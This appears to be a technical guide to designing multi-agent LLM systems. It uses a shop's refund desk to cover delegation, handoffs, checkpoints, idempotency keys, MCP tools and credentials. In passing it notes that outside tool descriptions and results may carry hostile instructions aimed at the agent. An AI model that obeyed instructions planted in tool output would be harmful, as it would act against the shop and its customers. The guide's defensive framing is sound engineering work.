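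Having a manager agent delegate tasks suits work whose steps the developer can't predict, but the run then depends on the manager's model choosing well and on the delegation tool working. Users of CrewAI's forum have reported trouble with both. In *Manager agent is not delegating the tasks appropriately*, a user wanted the manager to choose one of four shopping tasks to fit each request, but it always ran all four in sequence. In *Hierarchical Process - Manager Cannot Delegate Issue*, the manager could not delegate at all, because the tool accepted only the manager itself as a co-worker. These posts don't show how often such faults occur, and later releases may have fixed them, but a developer can check for both in the first test runs.

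Developers build managers in the Agents SDK and LangChain with a more general technique, *agent as tool*, in which one agent calls another for a subtask, as it would call any tool, and keeps control afterwards. In the Agents SDK, the developer writes `refunds.as_tool(...)` and adds the result to the manager's tool list. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends this when the manager should write the final answer or when the specialist has a limited job, such as summarizing or classifying.

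LangChain used to offer a ready-made supervisor in a package called `langgraph-supervisor`. LangChain's *Migrate from langgraph-supervisor* now tells developers that the company no longer actively maintains it, and that they should wrap each worker in a tool themselves. In pseudocode, a wrapper for the refunds agent might look like this:

```python
@tool
def decide_claim(message_id):
    """Decide a refund claim. Returns the outcome and amount."""
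    text = stored_text(message_id)
    result = refunds.run(text)
    return result.outcome, result.amount
```

The change was meant to give developers control over what each agent reads. The package had a setting that let them choose whether a worker returned all of its messages or only the last one. With a wrapper, the developer can pass anything to the worker and return anything from it with a few lines of ordinary code. Here the refunds agent gets the customer's exact words instead of the manager's paraphrase, and the manager gets back two values. In the forum thread *langchain 1.0*, a LangChain developer wrote that with a custom tool "it's really obvious how to do all the context engineering", which means choosing what each model receives as input. The same developer suggested naming the tool for the model that will call it, for example `plan_recipe` instead of `meal_agent_tool`.

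LangGraph can't identify agents wrapped in tool functions before they run, so its standard method for inspecting a run's state omits those agents' state. LangChain suggests a custom graph for developers who need to see that state or want to mix fixed steps with agents.

A wrapper can also return too little. LangChain's *Subagents* describes a common failure in which a worker makes the right tool calls but leaves the results out of its last message, which is all the manager receives. At the refund desk, the refunds agent might pay $38 and finish with "I have handled this claim." The manager would not have the amount, and might make one up or have the claim handled again. The wrapper above avoids this omission by returning the outcome and amount as separate fields.

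A manager also adds model calls. The three refund roles make seven calls in total to handle the cracked kettle request. A manager would add one call to start each role and one to finish, making eleven. At 400 requests a day, that is 4,400 calls instead of 2,800 for the fixed sequence, and the manager would nearly always choose the same order.

### Handoffs between peers

The model starts a handoff by calling what looks like a tool. In an example from OpenAI's *Handoffs*, an agent called Refund Agent appears in the other agent's tool list as `transfer_to_refund_agent`. After the handoff, the new agent is in charge of the reply.

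By default, the new agent receives the entire conversation so far. A developer can trim it with an `input_filter`, a function that takes the history and returns a new version. The library includes a filter that removes all tool calls. The developer can also require the first agent to fill in a field, such as the reason for an escalation, so that the program can log it.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a similar rule in its framework. In UK AISI's *Multi Agent*, a handoff lets the second agent read the conversation history and add to it, which an ordinary tool call does not. LangChain's *Multi-agent* uses the word more loosely, to cover either switching to another agent or only changing the current agent's instructions and tools.

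Handoffs suit live chat best because a customer transferred to the refunds agent can ask it a second question directly. But the application must record which agent was last active, or the customer's next message will go back to triage.

LangChain illustrates the difference with a user who asks an assistant to buy coffee. A handoff takes three model calls, and a manager with a subagent takes four, because the result has to go back through the manager. If the user then asks for another coffee, the handoff design needs only two more calls, since the coffee agent is still in charge, while the manager design needs four again. The manager design does better when the user asks for a comparison of three programming languages, because the manager can consult three subagents at once, using five calls and about 9,000 tokens. With handoffs, the agents must take turns and carry a growing history, which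 takes at least seven calls and 14,000 tokens. LangChain worked out these figures from simple examples rather than measuring real systems.

### The refund desk as a sequence and with handoffs

Here is the refund desk again, with handoffs in place of the fixed sequence:

```python
correspondence = Agent(tools=[send_email])
refunds = Agent(tools=[lookup_order, issue_refund],
                handoffs=[correspondence])
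triage = Agent(tools=[read_message],
               handoffs=[refunds, correspondence])

def handle(message_id):
    run(triage, message_id, max_turns=10)
```

Triage reads the message about the cracked kettle and transfers to refunds. The refunds agent looks up the order, pays the $38 and transfers to correspondence, which sends the email and ends the run. This takes seven model calls, the same as the sequence, because triage and refunds each use their last call to make a transfer instead of reporting a result.

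The inputs differ more. In the sequence, the correspondence agent starts with an outcome and an amount, while with handoffs it starts with the customer's message, the order record, the payment confirmation and every call that produced them. It could then write a warmer email that mentions the crack in the kettle, but it could also mention something from the order record that the shop didn't mean to share. Each of its calls also costs more because the input is longer.

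Handoffs can save work on other messages. If a customer only asks for the shop's opening hours, the triage agent can transfer her question straight to the correspondence agent. The sequence would send it through the refunds agent as well, unless the developer added a branch.

But the handoff version doesn't guarantee that all three agents run. The refunds agent could pay the $38 and then write "The refund is complete" instead of calling the transfer tool. Because that reply contains no tool call, the run would end without an email. Triage could also transfer a refund request straight to correspondence, which might tell the customer her money is on its way when nobody has issued a refund. Instructions make both mistakes less likely, and the program can check afterwards that each refund has a matching email. In the sequential version, code starts the correspondence agent every time, though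 the agent still has to call `send_email`.

For the refund desk, a fixed sequence with a branch for cases that go to staff is the better starting point. The shop already knows the order of the steps, so it gains little from letting models choose it. Handoffs would make more sense if the shop opened a live chat, where a customer might move from a refund to a delivery question and back.

### How errors add up

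Suppose each of the shop's 1,000 daily messages goes through five steps, and each step succeeds 98% of the time. The chance that all five succeed is 0.98 multiplied by itself five times:

0.98⁵ = 0.904, or 90.4%

So about 96 of the 1,000 messages fail at some step. If the developer halves the error rate at each step, from 2% to 1%, the chance of success rises to 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, and about 49 messages fail. For small error rates, the overall failure rate is roughly the number of steps times the error rate per step, or 5 × 2% = 10% in the original case. To get 99% of messages through all five steps, each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

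Extra steps also make failure more likely. With seven steps that each succeed 98% of the time, about 132 of every 1,000 messages fail. But the two model calls that the refund desk adds by using three roles only pass on results, so they should fail less often than the rest.

This calculation assumes that the steps fail independently, meaning that a message that has passed four steps is no more likely than any other to pass the fifth. In practice, the same messages tend to cause failures at more than one step. A rambling complaint about three different orders, for example, could cause errors in both triage and refunds. If each of the five steps fails on 20 messages in 1,000, the total number of failed messages can range from 20, if every step fails on the same ones, to 100, if no two steps fail on the same one. The independent estimate of 96 is near the top of that range, so when failures overlap,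 fewer messages usually fail than estimated.

It can also be worse if the 98% came from testing each step on tidy examples. In a real run, later steps get longer and messier inputs, including the mistakes of earlier steps, so they may succeed less often than in the tests. Outages also break the assumption. If the payment provider is down for an hour, every refund in that hour fails, even though the monthly average may still be close to 98%.

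Some errors can be corrected during the run. If triage copies an order number that doesn't exist, `lookup_order` returns an error, and the refunds agent can find the right number in the customer's message. Retries help when a failure is random and the program can detect it. If a lookup times out 2% of the time and the program tries once more, both attempts fail only 0.04% of the time, again assuming independence. But retrying won't fix a misread refund policy, because the misreading produces no error to trigger a retry, and the model would probably misread the policy the same way again. Retrying a payment can also send it twice if the first attempt went through.

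### Resuming after a crash

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the state from which an interrupted run can resume. LangGraph saves one after each round, which is a single node or several nodes running in parallel. CrewAI has a separate checkpointing feature that must be switched on and, by default, saves a checkpoint after each finished task. Saving more often, such as after every model call, reduces the work lost in a crash, but CrewAI warns that it can slow the system down.

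An interrupted LangGraph workflow resumes from its last checkpoint, though Runkle's announcement of LangGraph 1.0 promised that it "picks up exactly where it left off". *Durable Execution in LangGraph*, a developer's blog post, says an unfinished node runs again from its beginning, including any model calls and requests to outside services, and calls this the most important fact about the feature. The same happens when a developer goes back to an earlier checkpoint to study a bug. If the rerun steps include a payment tool that isn't in test mode, they could issue a real refund.

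How much work repeats also depends on where and how the framework saves checkpoints. Many LangGraph code samples use a checkpointer that keeps everything in memory, so the checkpoints are lost if the program crashes, and a production system needs a database instead. If an automatic checkpoint fails to save in CrewAI, the framework logs the failure and continues the run. After a later crash, the run would resume from an older checkpoint and repeat finished tasks.

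CrewAI flows have another mechanism, `@persist`, which saves the flow's data but doesn't necessarily skip completed steps. In the documentation's example, a flow whose first step adds one to a counter restarts from saved data, and the counter goes from 1 to 2 because that step runs again. If the step issued a refund, the developer would need to check the saved data before paying. The program also needs to supply the right run identifier, because CrewAI starts afresh without raising an error if it finds no saved data under the identifier it receives.

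A restored CrewAI run may also lack some of its safeguards. The checkpoint doesn't include functions the developer wrote to check a task's output, so those checks don't run after a restore. This is another reason to keep the refund limits inside `issue_refund`, where every payment has to pass them.

### How a repeated step pays twice

A crash at the wrong moment could cost the shop a second $38:

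1. The refunds agent calls `issue_refund` for order 5127.
2. The payment provider returns $38 to the customer's card.
3. The shop's server crashes before it records the refund or saves a checkpoint.
4. The server restarts, and the framework runs the refunds step again.
5. The agent looks up the order, finds no refund and calls `issue_refund` a second time.

`issue_refund` compares each request with earlier refunds, but the shop's records don't yet include this one. *Durable Agent Workflows Need Idempotency Before They Need Checkpoints* explains that saving more often can't solve the problem, because the shop's program may be unable to tell a crash just after the payment from a request that never reached the provider. Neither leaves a receipt, so only the provider knows whether it paid.

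The usual solution is a unique request key, also called an *idempotency key*. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The shop's code sends the key along with the refund:

```python
def issue_refund(order, amount, claim_id):
    check_limits(order, amount)
    key = "refund-" + claim_id    # same key on every attempt
    return payments.refund(order, amount, key=key)
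```

The provider stores the key with the result of the first request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the provider returns the stored confirmation instead of paying again. The restarted run then continues as if the first attempt had just succeeded. The program should supply `claim_id` from its own records, because a model might fill in a different value the second time.

Every attempt at the same refund must use the same key, and each separate refund needs its own. Amazon Web Services' *Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends deriving the key from the operation's inputs. A new random key for each attempt would not prevent duplicate payments. Including the amount is risky when a model chooses it, because a repeated run might produce $35 instead of $38, which would create a new key and a second payment. The order number alone is too broad, because a customer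 may validly claim for the kettle today and for a lamp from the same order next week. A claim number, which the shop's program creates once for each item in a message, avoids both problems.

If the customer writes twice about the same kettle, her two messages would get different claim numbers and keys, so the keys wouldn't prevent a second refund. The check for earlier refunds would, because the shop has normally recorded the first refund by the time her second message arrives. The shop therefore needs both the keys and the check. It should also find out how long its provider stores keys, since a run could wait over a weekend for a member of staff.

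If a service doesn't accept keys, the developer has to choose between running a step at least once, which can repeat it, and running it at most once, which can leave it undone. AWS recommends the first for reads and for calls that accept a key, and the second for actions such as charging a card or sending a one-off text message. For the shop's apology emails, running at least once seems better, because two apologies are better for a customer than none. For refunds through a provider that doesn't accept keys, the shop should turn off automatic retries and have someone check the provider's records after a crash.

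Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, which is still in pre-release, runs LangGraph's nodes inside a separate workflow system that adds timeouts and automatic retries. Request keys are more important in this setup, because a node that times out may already have done its work and a retry could repeat it.

### Runs that don't end

An agent can loop by itself, and a team can loop by passing work around. In the forum thread *Hierarchical process in CrewAI in 2025*, a user reported that the manager began a looping discussion until the program crashed. CrewAI's *Hierarchical Process* notes that delegation is now off by default and lists a cap on iterations. Switching delegation on for the workers as well as the manager makes loops more likely, because a worker can then pass a task on instead of doing it.

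The shop might add a handoff from refunds back to triage for mislabelled messages. Suppose a customer asks whether she could get a refund if the kettle she is about to buy turns out to be faulty. Triage labels this a refund request. The refunds agent finds no order and sends the message back as a question. Triage reads the word "refund" again and returns the message to the refunds agent. The message can keep passing between them because both agents are following their instructions, which give neither a reason to stop.

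The turn limit would eventually stop them, but the customer still wouldn't have an answer. Preventing the second return is better. In the Agents SDK, a handoff's `is_enabled` setting can be a function, so the program could allow one return to triage per message and then remove that option. The refunds agent would have to answer or refer the case to staff.

When agents are nested, a run can make many more model calls than each agent's turn limit suggests. If a manager may take ten turns and on each turn calls a worker with its own limit of ten, the run can make 110 model calls. Another layer of workers with the same limit would raise the maximum to 1,110. A single budget for the whole run, in calls or money, is easier to reason about than separate limits for each agent.

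If a run reaches its limit and the agents have only passed a message back and forth, the program can simply put the case in the staff queue. If the agents issued a refund before the run stopped, the program should attach the payment confirmation to the case so that the person who takes over doesn't pay the customer again.

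## Connecting agents to outside tools

The shop's own developers wrote the refund desk's four tools as functions. A developer can also use a ready-made tool from the framework's library, or connect the agent to an *MCP server*, a program that offers tools to AI applications through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The model receives the same kind of tool description in all three cases, but the tools differ in who wrote their code, where it runs and who can change it.

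### Three ways to attach a tool

To turn a function into a tool, the developer adds a marker line above it. In the Agents SDK, `lookup_order` could look like this:

```python
@function_tool
def lookup_order(order_id: int) -> str:
    """Return the items, prices, delivery date and earlier refunds
    for one order. Use before deciding a refund."""
    return orders.summary(order_id)
```

From these lines the framework builds the definition that goes to the model:

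```json
{"name": "lookup_order",
 "description": "Return the items, prices, delivery date and earlier refunds for one order. Use before deciding a refund.",
 "parameters": {"type": "object",
                "properties": {"order_id": {"type": "integer"}},
                "required": ["order_id"]}}
```

The definition leaves out the last line of the function, which carries out the task. The model has to choose a tool based on its name, description and schema, so a vague description can cause errors even when the code is correct.

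Ready-made tools save the developer from writing that code. OpenAI's *ツール*, the Japanese edition of its tools guide, lists web search, file search and image generation among the tools that run on OpenAI's servers. But with a ready-made tool, the provider decides which arguments the model fills in. A general-purpose email tool would probably let the model pick the recipient, while the shop's `send_email` fills in the customer's address automatically.

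An MCP server suits a service that another company runs. Suppose the shop's courier has a server with 30 tools, and the shop wants only `track_parcel`, to help customers who write that their order hasn't arrived. The shop doesn't need to write code for the courier's systems, but the courier can change the tool at any time.

The payment provider might have an MCP server too, with its own refund tool. Connecting the refunds agent to it would be a mistake, because the agent could then issue refunds without passing the four checks inside `issue_refund`. The shop should keep its own function for payments.

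### How MCP works

When frameworks and services share a standard protocol, each implements it once. Connecting three frameworks to ten services then takes 13 implementations instead of 30 separate connectors.

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 and gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025, according to *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026). The July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported a fourfold increase for the year and counted over 950 servers in Claude's directory. Agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries at Honeycomb, which sells software monitoring. This is a more direct sign of use, though it comes from a single company.

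The messages are requests and replies in JSON, a plain-text data format. The framework acts as the *client*, which sends the requests. It first asks the courier's server for its tools:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/list",
 "params": {"_meta": {
   "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
   "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}}}}
```

The server replies with a definition of each tool. Only one is shown here:

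```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "result": {
   "resultType": "complete",
   "tools": [{
     "name": "track_parcel",
     "description": "Return the delivery status of one parcel.",
     "inputSchema": {"type": "object",
       "properties": {"tracking_number": {"type": "string"}},
       "required": ["tracking_number"]}}],
   "ttlMs": 3600000, "cacheScope": "public"}}
```

The framework copies the name, description and schema into the model's input, next to those of the shop's own tools. If the model then returns a call to `track_parcel`, the framework forwards it (with the same `_meta` fields, left out here for space):

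```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "track_parcel",
            "arguments": {"tracking_number": "PX4410"}}}
```

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "result": {
   "resultType": "complete",
   "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Delivered 2 December, 14:10"}],
   "isError": false}}
```

The text in `content` comes from outside the shop, as does the tool's description, and either could contain hostile instructions.

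The two `_meta` fields in the first request are required. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) obliges servers to reject any request that lacks them. The sample request in the release announcement leaves both out, so a developer who copied it would get an error.

### What changed in July 2026

The current version of the protocol, 2026-07-28, replaced the one dated 2025-11-25. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists dozens of changes, including several to authorization and four others that affect how agents use tools.

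**Sessions.** A client used to open a session before its first tool call. The server returned a session number, which every later request had to include. If the courier ran ten copies of its server, either each client had to keep reaching the copy that issued its number, or the copies had to share a store of sessions. Now each request contains everything the server needs, so any copy can answer it. This mostly benefits companies that run servers, and a developer who only connects to them through a framework may not notice the change.

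Some jobs take several tool calls, which the agent can link with an identifier. To send back a broken kettle, the agent might call `create_return`, get the identifier `ret_7c1e`, and pass it as an ordinary argument to `book_collection`. The server keeps the details of the return under that identifier. The Model Context Protocol team argued in May that this often works better than a hidden session, because the model can pass an identifier from one tool to another. Identifiers are also easier to follow in a trace.

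But the model or the developer can lose the identifier. In the fixed sequence, the correspondence agent receives only the refunds agent's decision, so that decision needs a field for `ret_7c1e` if a later step will use it. Having an identifier also shouldn't be enough to grant access. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the tools section of the final specification, advises servers that require a login to check on every call whether the caller may use the identifier it sent.

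**Cached tool lists.** In the reply above, `ttlMs` lets the client treat the list as fresh for an hour. By default, the Agents SDK requests each server's tool list on every agent run, which would mean 400 requests a day for the refunds agent. A client that followed the one-hour hint would make about 24. A `cacheScope` of "public" lets different users share the stored list, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), so a server that gives users different tools should use "private". Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* lists the official Python kit's defaults as zero milliseconds and "private", so servers built with the kit get no caching unless their developers turn it on.

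If the courier renames a tool before the hour is up, the model will call a name that no longer exists. The client should fetch the tool list again when it gets the resulting error.

**Input during a call.** A server sometimes needs an answer before it can finish. Previously it sent the client a question of its own while the original call stayed open, as Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, describes. Now the server ends the call with a result like this:

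```json
{"resultType": "input_required",
 "inputRequests": {"fee": {
   "method": "elicitation/create",
   "params": {"mode": "form",
     "message": "Collection costs $6. Book it?",
     "requestedSchema": {"type": "object",
       "properties": {"ok": {"type": "boolean"}},
       "required": ["ok"]}}}},
 "requestState": "eyJzdGVwIjoxfQ..."}
```

The client collects the answer and repeats the `book_collection` call with a new `id`, the answer, and the unchanged `requestState` string. That string holds whatever the server needs to continue, so a different copy of the server can finish the job.

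The string passes through the client, so Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) tells servers to treat it as something an attacker may have altered. A signature and a short expiry time help, but neither stops someone from sending a valid string twice. For an action that must happen only once, the server has to keep its own record.

Nobody is watching the run at the refund desk to answer the question about the $6. The shop can leave the feature for such questions out of `clientCapabilities`, as the first request above does. The server then isn't allowed to send questions, and it has to return an error if it can't proceed without an answer. After an error, the program can put the case in the staff queue.

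Developers should work from the final specification, because articles about the release candidate are still online. The candidate's announcement spelled the result type `inputRequired`, but the final version uses `input_required`, and a client must treat a type it doesn't recognize as invalid.

### Narrow tools and general tools

The shop could replace `lookup_order` with `run_query`, a tool that runs any database command the model writes. Such tools are common. One of the MCP specification's examples is `execute_sql`, which takes a region and a query in SQL, the usual language for databases.

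| | `lookup_order(order_id)` | `run_query(sql)` |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it can answer | What is in this order? | Anything the database can answer |
| What the model must get right | One number | Table names, column names, conditions and syntax |
| How a mistake looks | An unknown order, or the wrong one | A syntax error, or a believable wrong answer |
| Worst case with read access | One stranger's order in the conversation | The whole customer table in the conversation |
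| Worst case with write access | None, since it only reads | Altered or deleted records |

A wrong answer that looks believable causes the shop the most trouble. Suppose order 5127 contained a $25 lamp as well as the $38 kettle. A query that added up the order would return $63. The refunds agent might then refund $63 for the kettle, and `issue_refund` would allow it, because the customer paid $63 for that order. `lookup_order` lists each item with its price, so the model can't make that mistake in the query. This leaves fewer ways for the model to go wrong, though it could still choose the wrong line.

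On the other hand, `lookup_order` can't help a customer who has lost her order number. A general tool could search by her email address. A second narrow tool, `find_orders`, could do the same, with the program filling in the address the message came from so that the agent would get only that customer's orders.

A general tool is better for an employee who asks new questions every day, can recognize an odd answer, and works on a read-only copy of the database. That copy prevents deletions but still exposes every record in it. Supabase, a database company, plans to use MCP's new input requests to have a person confirm queries that would delete data.

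Narrow tools are the better default for an agent that does the same job many times a day. If the developers can't predict which tools the agent will need, they can give it a general tool like `run_query` on test data, read the queries it writes, and build narrow tools for the common ones.

### How many tools are too many?

Using narrow tools means an agent needs more of them, and MCP servers add many at once. Every model call includes the definitions of all these tools. If each of the courier's 30 definitions took 150 tokens, they would add 4,500 input tokens to each call. The refunds agent makes at least three calls per request, so for 400 requests a day the shop would pay for at least 5.4 million extra input tokens, nearly all of them describing tools the agent never uses.

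A long list of tools also makes it harder for the model to choose the right one. If the courier offers `track_parcel`, `get_shipment` and `find_delivery`, the model has to tell them apart using a one-sentence description of each. Overlap probably matters as much as the number of tools, for which Anthropic's rough limit is 20, since 20 tools with distinct jobs are easier to tell apart than five that all find parcels.

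*Tool search* keeps most tool definitions out of the model's input until it needs them. In OpenAI's version, the developer marks tools with `defer_loading` and adds a search tool. The model searches for the tools it needs, and the matching definitions are added to its input. OpenAI supports this in its Responses API for gpt-5.4 and later models. It recommends grouping tools into named sets or MCP servers, because its models were mainly trained to search those and grouping usually saves more tokens.

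Whether the agent also picks the right tool more often depends on how reliably the search finds that tool. Suppose a model picks correctly 90% of the time from the full list and 97% of the time from a short list that includes the right tool. If the search finds the right tool 95% of the time, the agent succeeds in 0.95 × 0.97, or about 92%, of cases. If the search finds it only 90% of the time, success drops to about 87%, which is worse than the 90% without a search. The shop can measure these rates by replaying a few hundred old messages with each setup and counting the wrong choices.

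Tool search suits an assistant that might need any of several hundred tools. The refunds agent needs the same three or four every time, so the shop should load those and remove the rest. Removing them also limits what the agent can do, whereas an agent can still search for a deferred tool and use it.

### Loading and filtering a server's tools

All three frameworks can connect to the courier's server and keep only `track_parcel`. In CrewAI, the developer can name the tool after a `#` in the address:

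```python
Agent(role=ROLE, goal=GOAL, backstory=RULES,
      mcps=["https://mcp.courier.example/mcp#track_parcel"])
```

LangChain's Python library loads every tool as an ordinary list, which the developer can filter before building the agent:

```python
client = MultiServerMCPClient(
    {"courier": {"transport": "http", "url": URL}})
tools = [t for t in await client.get_tools()
         if t.name == "track_parcel"]
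agent = create_agent(MODEL, tools)
```

The Agents SDK has a filter setting on the connection:

```python
async with MCPServerStreamableHttp(
        name="courier", params={"url": URL},
        tool_filter=create_static_tool_filter(
            allowed_tool_names=["track_parcel"])) as server:
    agent = Agent(name="Refunds", instructions=RULES,
                  mcp_servers=[server])
```

Without a filter, the agent gets all 30 tools. CrewAI and OpenAI both let developers list either the tools to allow or the tools to block. An allow list is safer because if the courier later adds a `cancel_parcel` tool, the agent won't get it automatically, as it would with a block list. Both frameworks also accept a function that decides which tools each agent gets. CrewAI's example keeps any tool with "delete" in its name from an agent whose role is code reviewer, but it would still allow a tool called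 `purge_file`.

Two servers may each have a tool called `search`. CrewAI avoids the clash by adding the server's name to each tool's name, and the Korean edition of OpenAI's guide, *모델 컨텍스트 프로토콜 (MCP)*, describes an optional setting that does the same. But if a tool called `book_collection` is renamed, a rule that requires approval for it might not match the new name. Version 2 of LangChain's JavaScript adapter changed its default tool names, and LangChain warns developers to review any approval rules that refer to tools by name.

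That adapter also handles a server's requests for input by pausing the agent until the application supplies an answer. This requires a checkpointer because the run may have to wait for hours.

The Agents SDK can instead let OpenAI's servers connect to the tools, list them and call them without going through the developer's program. OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* recommends this for public servers, and a local connection when the developer's program should control filtering or approvals. The courier's tools concern real customers' parcels, so the shop has reason to keep the connection local.

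### Faults and how they look in a trace

Choosing the wrong tool is easiest to spot when the call fails, as when an agent passes order number 5127 to `track_parcel` and the courier finds nothing. The mistake is harder to spot when the call returns a plausible result. For example, an agent that calls `find_delivery` may get the expected delivery date and treat it as the date the parcel arrived. Reviewers should compare the tool's description with how the agent used the result. It often helps to add a line to the description about when not to use the tool.

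**Invented arguments** are values with no source. The reviewer can find them by searching the earlier part of the trace for each argument. If the agent asks for parcel PX5127 and that string appears in no earlier message or result, the model probably made it up from the order number.

MCP separates errors in the request itself, such as an unknown tool, from errors while running a tool, which arrive as a normal result with `isError` set to true. Clients should pass the second kind to the model so that it can correct itself, which is easier when the message is specific. If the server returns "No parcel PX5127. Use the tracking number from the order record", the model can look up the right number, but if it returns "Error 400", the model may guess again. A guess might eventually match a stranger's parcel, which is a reason for the program to supply the number itself.

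A **timeout after the action succeeded** can look like this:

```text
create_return(order=5127)        -> return_id ret_7c1e
book_collection(ret_7c1e, Fri)   -> timeout after 10 s
book_collection(ret_7c1e, Fri)   -> booked, reference C-882
```

The trace can't show whether the first booking went through, so the courier's records may contain two bookings and two $6 fees. A framework can also hide the repeat by retrying automatically. OpenAI's *Model context protocol (MCP)* describes a setting, `max_retry_attempts`, that automatically retries both requests for the tool list and tool calls. Automatic retries are convenient for `track_parcel` but risky for `book_collection`, so the shop could use one connection with retries for tools that only read data and a separate connection without retries for tools that take actions.

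The July version of MCP makes this more urgent. If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client can no longer resume it and must send the request again under a new `id`. The server therefore can't use the `id` to recognize a repeat, and needs an idempotency key among the tool's arguments. To keep the model from choosing that key, the developer can set it in a function that can change a call's arguments before the call is sent to the server. LangChain's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* calls this function an interceptor.

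For slow jobs, an optional part of MCP called Tasks lets the server immediately return an identifier, which the client then uses to check progress. McCaffrey notes that a client can store the identifier and resume checking after a crash. But if the connection breaks before the identifier arrives, the client still can't tell whether the job started.

**Results that are too long** show up as one very large entry, followed by either an error from the model's provider or an answer that ignores part of the data. A parcel's full scan history could run to hundreds of lines when the agent needs only the last one. The shop can change its own tools to return less, and can use an interceptor to shorten results from the courier's tools before the model receives them.

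Part of a tool's result can also fail to reach the model. An MCP tool may return both text for the model and structured data for the program. LangChain's Python adapter gives the model only the text unless the developer adds the rest, while the Agents SDK has a setting to prefer the structured data. If the courier put the delivery date only in the structured data, the same tool would work with one framework and appear to return nothing useful with the other. The MCP specification recommends that servers also include the structured data in the text, but doesn't require it.

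A failed connection sometimes shows up as a missing tool call. If CrewAI can't reach the courier's server, it logs a warning and runs the agent without that server's tools. The refunds agent might then decide a claim for a missing parcel without tracking the parcel, and its conversation would show no error. Before starting a run, the program should check that the tools a decision depends on have loaded.

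## Giving each agent credentials and only the access it needs

Once a tool has loaded, an agent can call it in any run, with any arguments that fit the schema. The developer still has to decide which credential the tool uses and which calls it should reject. At the refund desk, these choices matter most for the refunds agent, which reads messages from strangers and can move money.

### Names, identities and permissions

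In the Agents SDK, `name="Refunds"` is only a label that makes traces easier to read. A developer can give any agent that name, and a model can write it in any message. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the identities that agents use today as "self-declared strings".

An *authenticated identity* is one that the receiving service can check, usually because the caller holds a secret key or token. The payment provider can tell from the shop's key that a request came from a program holding that key, but not which agent asked for the refund or which customer's message led to it.

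*Authorization* is permission for a particular action, such as refunding $38 on order 5127 today. Whether the shop should allow it depends on who owns the order, how much the customer paid and whether she has already been refunded.

A tool list can't determine whether a particular request should be allowed, because the developer writes the list before any message arrives. The refunds agent has `issue_refund` in its list whether the customer asks about her own order or about order 6001, which belongs to someone else. The function therefore has to check on each request that the order belongs to the customer.

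The same goes for a *scope*, a named permission (such as reading orders) attached to an access token. A token with a scope for issuing refunds would cover order 6001 as well as order 5127. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists relying on a token's scopes without further checks on the server as a common mistake.

The shop also needs to verify who the customer is, because its ownership check compares the order's owner with the sender of the message, and anyone can forge the From line of an email. The shop's mail system should verify the sending domain, or the shop could accept claims only through a form behind a login. A forger would gain little here, since the money and the reply go to the real customer. The risk would be greater if an agent could change a delivery address.

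### Three ways to hold access

| | Shared service account | Access on behalf of a user | Identity for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | Every agent uses the same key | A person grants a token covering some of what she can do herself | Each agent has its own key and permissions |
| Main merit | There is one key to set up and replace | The service can apply that person's existing limits | Logs show which agent acted, and the shop can cut off one agent alone |
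| Main failure | One leak exposes everything that any agent can do | The agent can use all the access in the token, including for things she never asked for | Someone has to issue, renew and withdraw many keys |
| Best use | Early tests with fake data | An assistant working for an employee | Unattended agents with different jobs |

A shared account would undo much of the separation between the three roles. If `send_email` used a key that also allowed refunds, a flaw in the email code could cost the shop money.

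Access on behalf of the customer can't cover payments, because customers have no right to issue refunds to themselves. It would work well for `lookup_order`, because a request made with the customer's own token would not return a stranger's order, even if the agent had the wrong order number. But customers would have to log in, and many just send an email.

Giving each agent its own identity is the best of the three options for this desk. That identity doesn't identify the customer, so the program should attach the claim number to every call and log it with the agent's identity.

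Separate keys help less if all the agents run in one program, because a break-in could expose every key the program has loaded. Zou and colleagues similarly criticize several tools for governing agents because they run in the same process as the agents they are supposed to control. The shop could move `issue_refund` into a small separate service that alone holds the payment key. A separate service is more work to run, but it is most likely to be worthwhile for this tool.

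### Where to keep the secrets

Keys should stay out of the model's input, and also out of source code, which developers copy and share. A better place for them is a secret manager, a service that stores encrypted keys and releases each one only to the programs allowed to use it. The tool's code fetches the key when needed and keeps it out of the trace.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says that MCP servers running on the same machine as the agent should usually take credentials from the environment, meaning the settings a program receives when it starts. A program often inherits all the settings of the program that started it, so the developer should pass each server only the settings it needs.

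If an access token expires quickly, a thief can use it only briefly. But a program may also hold a *refresh token*, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. A thief who steals the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens after the old ones expire, so the refresh token needs at least as much protection as the access token.

### The Drift theft

Businesses put Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft, on their websites to find sales leads. Drift passes those leads to Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records, and to do this it held access tokens to its customers' Salesforce accounts.

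In August 2025 somebody used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the theft from August 8 to at least August 18. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organizations.

Because the tokens were valid, the thief could export user records and support cases with ordinary queries, without tricking the chat agent's model or finding a flaw in Salesforce. The thief then searched the exported data for passwords and keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. A thief could steal passwords the same way from a shop that lets customers and staff paste them into messages.

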